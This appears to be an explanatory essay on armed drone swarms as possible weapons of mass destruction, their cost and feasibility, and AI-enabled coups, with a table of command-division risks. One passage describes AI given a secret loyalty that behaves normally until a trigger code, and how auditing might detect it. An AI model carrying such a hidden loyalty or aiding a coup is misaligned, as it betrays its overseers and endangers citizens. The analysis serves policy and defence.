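Swarms of armed drones resemble weapons of mass destruction in the amount of harm they can do, since an attacker can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any threshold for mass casualties. They also raise a similar moral problem, because current software can't reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. Coordination can make this worse, since one drone that mistakes refugees' cars for military trucks may pass the error to all the others. But swarms kill with conventional bullets and explosives, which leave behind no disease or radiation.

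*In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) uses a rough minimum of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. Together they would carry about 184 kilograms of explosive, roughly as much as two standard 500-pound aircraft bombs. The swarm would be more dangerous than the bombs because it could hit 1,000 separate targets. Kallenborn calls the threshold arbitrary and says researchers would need to model different swarms to find a better one.

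Intel flew 2,018 drones at once in 2018, and light shows in China have since used more than 10,000. These displays show that computers can keep thousands of drones from colliding. But the drones follow planned routes in good weather, and nobody is trying to shoot them down.

Turchin asks a more extreme question, whether drones could kill everyone. He assumes 10 billion people and one drone for each. The cheapest small camera drones cost about $30 in 2018, and he expected mass production to cut this to $10 or less. He treats $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon. He also assumes that every drone kills someone, whereas the last column of the table uses a rate of only 30%, in line with the failure rates of FPV drones in Ukraine.

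| Price per drone | Cost if every drone kills | Cost if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (a typical FPV drone in 2026) | $5 trillion | $17 trillion |
| $30 | $300 billion | $1 trillion |
| $10 | $100 billion | $330 billion |
| $1 | $10 billion | $33 billion |

At today's prices, even the lower estimate is 50 times Turchin's limit. Delivering the drones would be at least as hard as paying for them. At 100 grams each, 10 billion drones would weigh a million tons. A small battery-powered drone can fly only a kilometer or two, so someone would have to carry them close to every person on Earth.

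Turchin turns these and other objections into conditions. Drones would have to cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1. They would have to travel more than 1,000 kilometers, possibly aboard larger carriers, and get past defenses. Governments would have to build enormous numbers of them during intense conflict, then use them against civilians or lose control of them. Superintelligent AI would also have to arrive some years after cheap killer drones, or it would be the greater danger. This last condition looks less likely to be met than it did in 2018, because AI has advanced much faster than tiny long-range aircraft.

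He puts the chance of human extinction from swarms at about 1%, a judgment that doesn't follow from the cost estimates. He thinks swarms are more likely to add to the damage of a world war in which states also use nuclear and biological weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also examine whether swarms could contribute to a global catastrophe, along with the barriers to building them and the reasons not to.

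An attack on one city is far more plausible. Choussat estimates that one large carrier could release hundreds to tens of thousands of small drones. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia for its June 2025 attack on bombers, and that, according to Ukrainian agents, AI took over when the drones lost contact with their pilots. But a state's intelligence service took about 18 months to prepare that operation, and 117 drones is far below Kallenborn's threshold.

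### Would a small group use one?

Many defenses work against at least some drones. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone products on the market by 2020, and ordinary machine guns and nets can help. Choussat replies that these protect particular places, not whole cities. Jamming does little against a drone that needs no radio link, and buildings block a defender's view and the electromagnetic pulses that could disable a swarm. Defenders also have to install their equipment in advance, so an attacker can study it.

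Simulations don't settle the question. In one that Kallenborn describes, eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defenses and would probably have hit it four times. Jamming equipment that already existed would have greatly reduced the number of hits. A city is less well defended than a destroyer, but a few hits would disrupt it less.

A small group can kill people more simply with a truck or a rifle, which requires no engineers or secret workshop. Building a swarm would require testing, storage and many people who could give the plan away, and Kallenborn stresses in his later chapter that swarms need a strong industrial base. Even well-funded groups have struggled with complicated weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and ample money, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people, but a purer agent and a better way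 to spread it could have killed far more.

This makes a homemade swarm of 1,000 drones unlikely in the near future. The objection is weaker if states mass-produce swarms and a group steals or receives one, since someone else will have done the engineering. Kempkey and colleagues report that about 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. A group would also be most likely to get hold of an army's drones in those countries.

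Kallenborn thinks swarms would not be good deterrents for states, because an enemy with many possible defenses may not believe the threat. Choussat, however, thinks weak states will want them, because swarms could besiege a city without spreading uncontrollably as a biological weapon could. Both could be right, since a swarm may frighten a neighbor with few defenses but be a poor threat against a prepared great power.

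If governments accepted Kallenborn's classification, the treaties that ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and orbit would cover these swarms. He also suggests that states could limit a swarm's size, though he concedes that a limit of 1,000 might just lead states to build swarms of 999. Such rules would restrain governments more than hidden groups, but they might still help by leaving fewer large swarms for anyone to steal.

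### When soldiers refuse

For now, only governments can afford very large automated forces, and a ruler could use them against the country's own people. Human armies have sometimes stopped rulers from using such force, as in Moscow in 1991. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 legislators gathered there and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, attributed the quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly.

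Soldiers are not a dependable check on a ruler, but a ruler always has to worry that some of them will refuse orders. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other units opened fire on the crowds in June. Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered, including torture and rape, which a machine would not commit out of anger or boredom.

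Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how AI could remove this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. They describe three dangers. AI that replaces soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one leader. Developers could give AI a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it receives a signal. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The plotters could be heads of state, generals or AI company executives. Davidson and colleagues think a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

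Automation also makes a plot easier to hide, because fewer people need to take part. If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it, a coup that needs 500 people has a 99% chance of discovery, while one that needs 20 has only an 18% chance. Plotters also don't need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

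The danger depends on how many military jobs people still do. Today's drone units need pilots, mechanics and drivers, any of whom can refuse to work. These workers could gradually lose that power as machines take over repair and supply, even if no single purchase looks like preparation for a coup.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that once ordinary people with guns could defeat armored horsemen, rulers needed mass armies and had to offer the public something in return. By the same argument, a ruler with robot soldiers and an automated economy would need much less from the public and could ignore even very large protests.

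Readers of the essay raised two good objections. First, infantry with pikes and guns had largely displaced the mounted knight by about 1500, yet most of Europe did not become democratic for centuries. Second, holding territory requires some cooperation from the people who live there, since a hostile population can sabotage mines and power lines. The essay's defenders answered that robots could guard the few sites that matter. A critic doubted that any practical number of robots could do so unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. That offers little reassurance, because some rulers have been willing, and Kallenborn warns that swarms could make genocide easier by identifying victims from their appearance.

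### Replacing the soldier's conscience

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy it from several suppliers. If each of five commanders controls a fifth of the automated forces, a plotter has to win over several of them. With several suppliers, a secret loyalty in one company's software wouldn't affect every weapon. But a president who appoints all five commanders can choose loyal ones, and five forces that cannot easily combine would be weaker against an invasion.

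Designers could also build weapons to refuse unlawful orders. For example, a drone could be unable to fire inside its own country without a court's approval. In some cases this might work better than human conscience, because a ruler couldn't bribe or frighten the machine. However, lawyers often disagree about what is legal in an emergency, and a ruler may already have changed the law. An enemy might also feed the weapon false information to make it refuse a lawful order, and whoever controls the software updates could remove the restriction.

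Ordinary testing may not reveal a secret loyalty. If the trigger is a code of 12 random letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take around 3,000 years. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine the AI's training data and training code as well as its behavior. They also want security strict enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with the AI.

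Legislatures have long controlled armies by granting them authority that expires. From 1689, the English Parliament approved the law on army discipline for only about a year at a time, and the US Constitution limits army funding to two years. A legislature could also require that automated weapons stop working unless it renews a digital key. This requirement would have helped in Seoul only if the legislators could still meet and the president's engineers couldn't bypass the lock. It would also give a foreign enemy a reason to attack the legislature.

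Courts face a similar problem, because a judge who declares a deployment illegal still relies on someone else to switch off the machines. Laws and courts are most useful before a crisis, when they can require audits, divide command and punish officials who hide weapons or software. After a coup has begun, people with physical control over part of the force matter more.

### Should citizens have their own swarms?

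Another proposal is to let citizens hold weapons comparable to the government's, perhaps by 3D printing them. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* in 1788 that an armed public could resist a tyrant. He estimated that the United States could support a standing army of at most 30,000 men, who would face almost half a million armed citizens. His argument relied on the limited number of soldiers a government could recruit and pay, a limit that does not apply to a government that can manufacture automated weapons to replace soldiers.

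Citizens with drones could still make repression harder. Ukrainian volunteers have built many drones in small workshops, which suggests that a population can organize production quickly. But a ruler usually has supporters, who would be armed too, so the result could be civil war.

The strongest objection to the proposal is that it multiplies the chances of disaster. Suppose a million people in a country own swarms capable of mass killing, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing one in a given year. There would be ten such attacks a year on average. If only 1,000 people with the same chance of misuse controlled the swarms, there would be one attack a century on average. The other owners could not prevent most attacks by threatening revenge, since some attackers would be hidden or suicidal.

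Spreading weapons to guard against tyranny therefore makes it easier for small groups to get them, while concentrating weapons to keep them from small groups makes a coup easier. Dividing command within an army creates a milder version of this tradeoff. Suppose a country divides 100,000 drones equally among independent commanders. A coup needs a majority of the commanders, and each has a 30% chance of joining. Each also has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of their drones to a thief or a rogue subordinate.

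| Number of commanders | Chance that a majority joins a coup | Chance of at least one loss in ten years | Drones lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 100,000 |
| 5 | 16% | 5% | 20,000 |
| 15 | 5% | 14% | About 6,700 |
| 101 | Less than 0.01% | 64% | About 1,000 |

Dividing the force among commanders makes a coup much less likely. It also makes losing part of the force more likely, but each loss is smaller. Even with 101 commanders, one commander's share is about as large as Kallenborn's threshold for a weapon of mass destruction. The calculation also assumes that the commanders choose independently, which they wouldn't if the ruler had picked them all for loyalty.

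A country could reduce both risks by requiring two separate authorities to approve any launch, so that both a thief and a president would need two keys. This would slow any launch, and an attack that killed one keyholder could leave the whole force unusable. Governments could accept these drawbacks more easily for weapons that attack people and cities than for guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

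Towns and regional governments could also own defensive equipment, such as nets and interceptor drones, without owning swarms of attack drones. This equipment would offer some protection against both a terrorist's drones and a ruler's, and a thief could do less harm with it than with attack drones. It would be of little use against tanks or a police force, and a ruler could arrest its operators before launching an attack.
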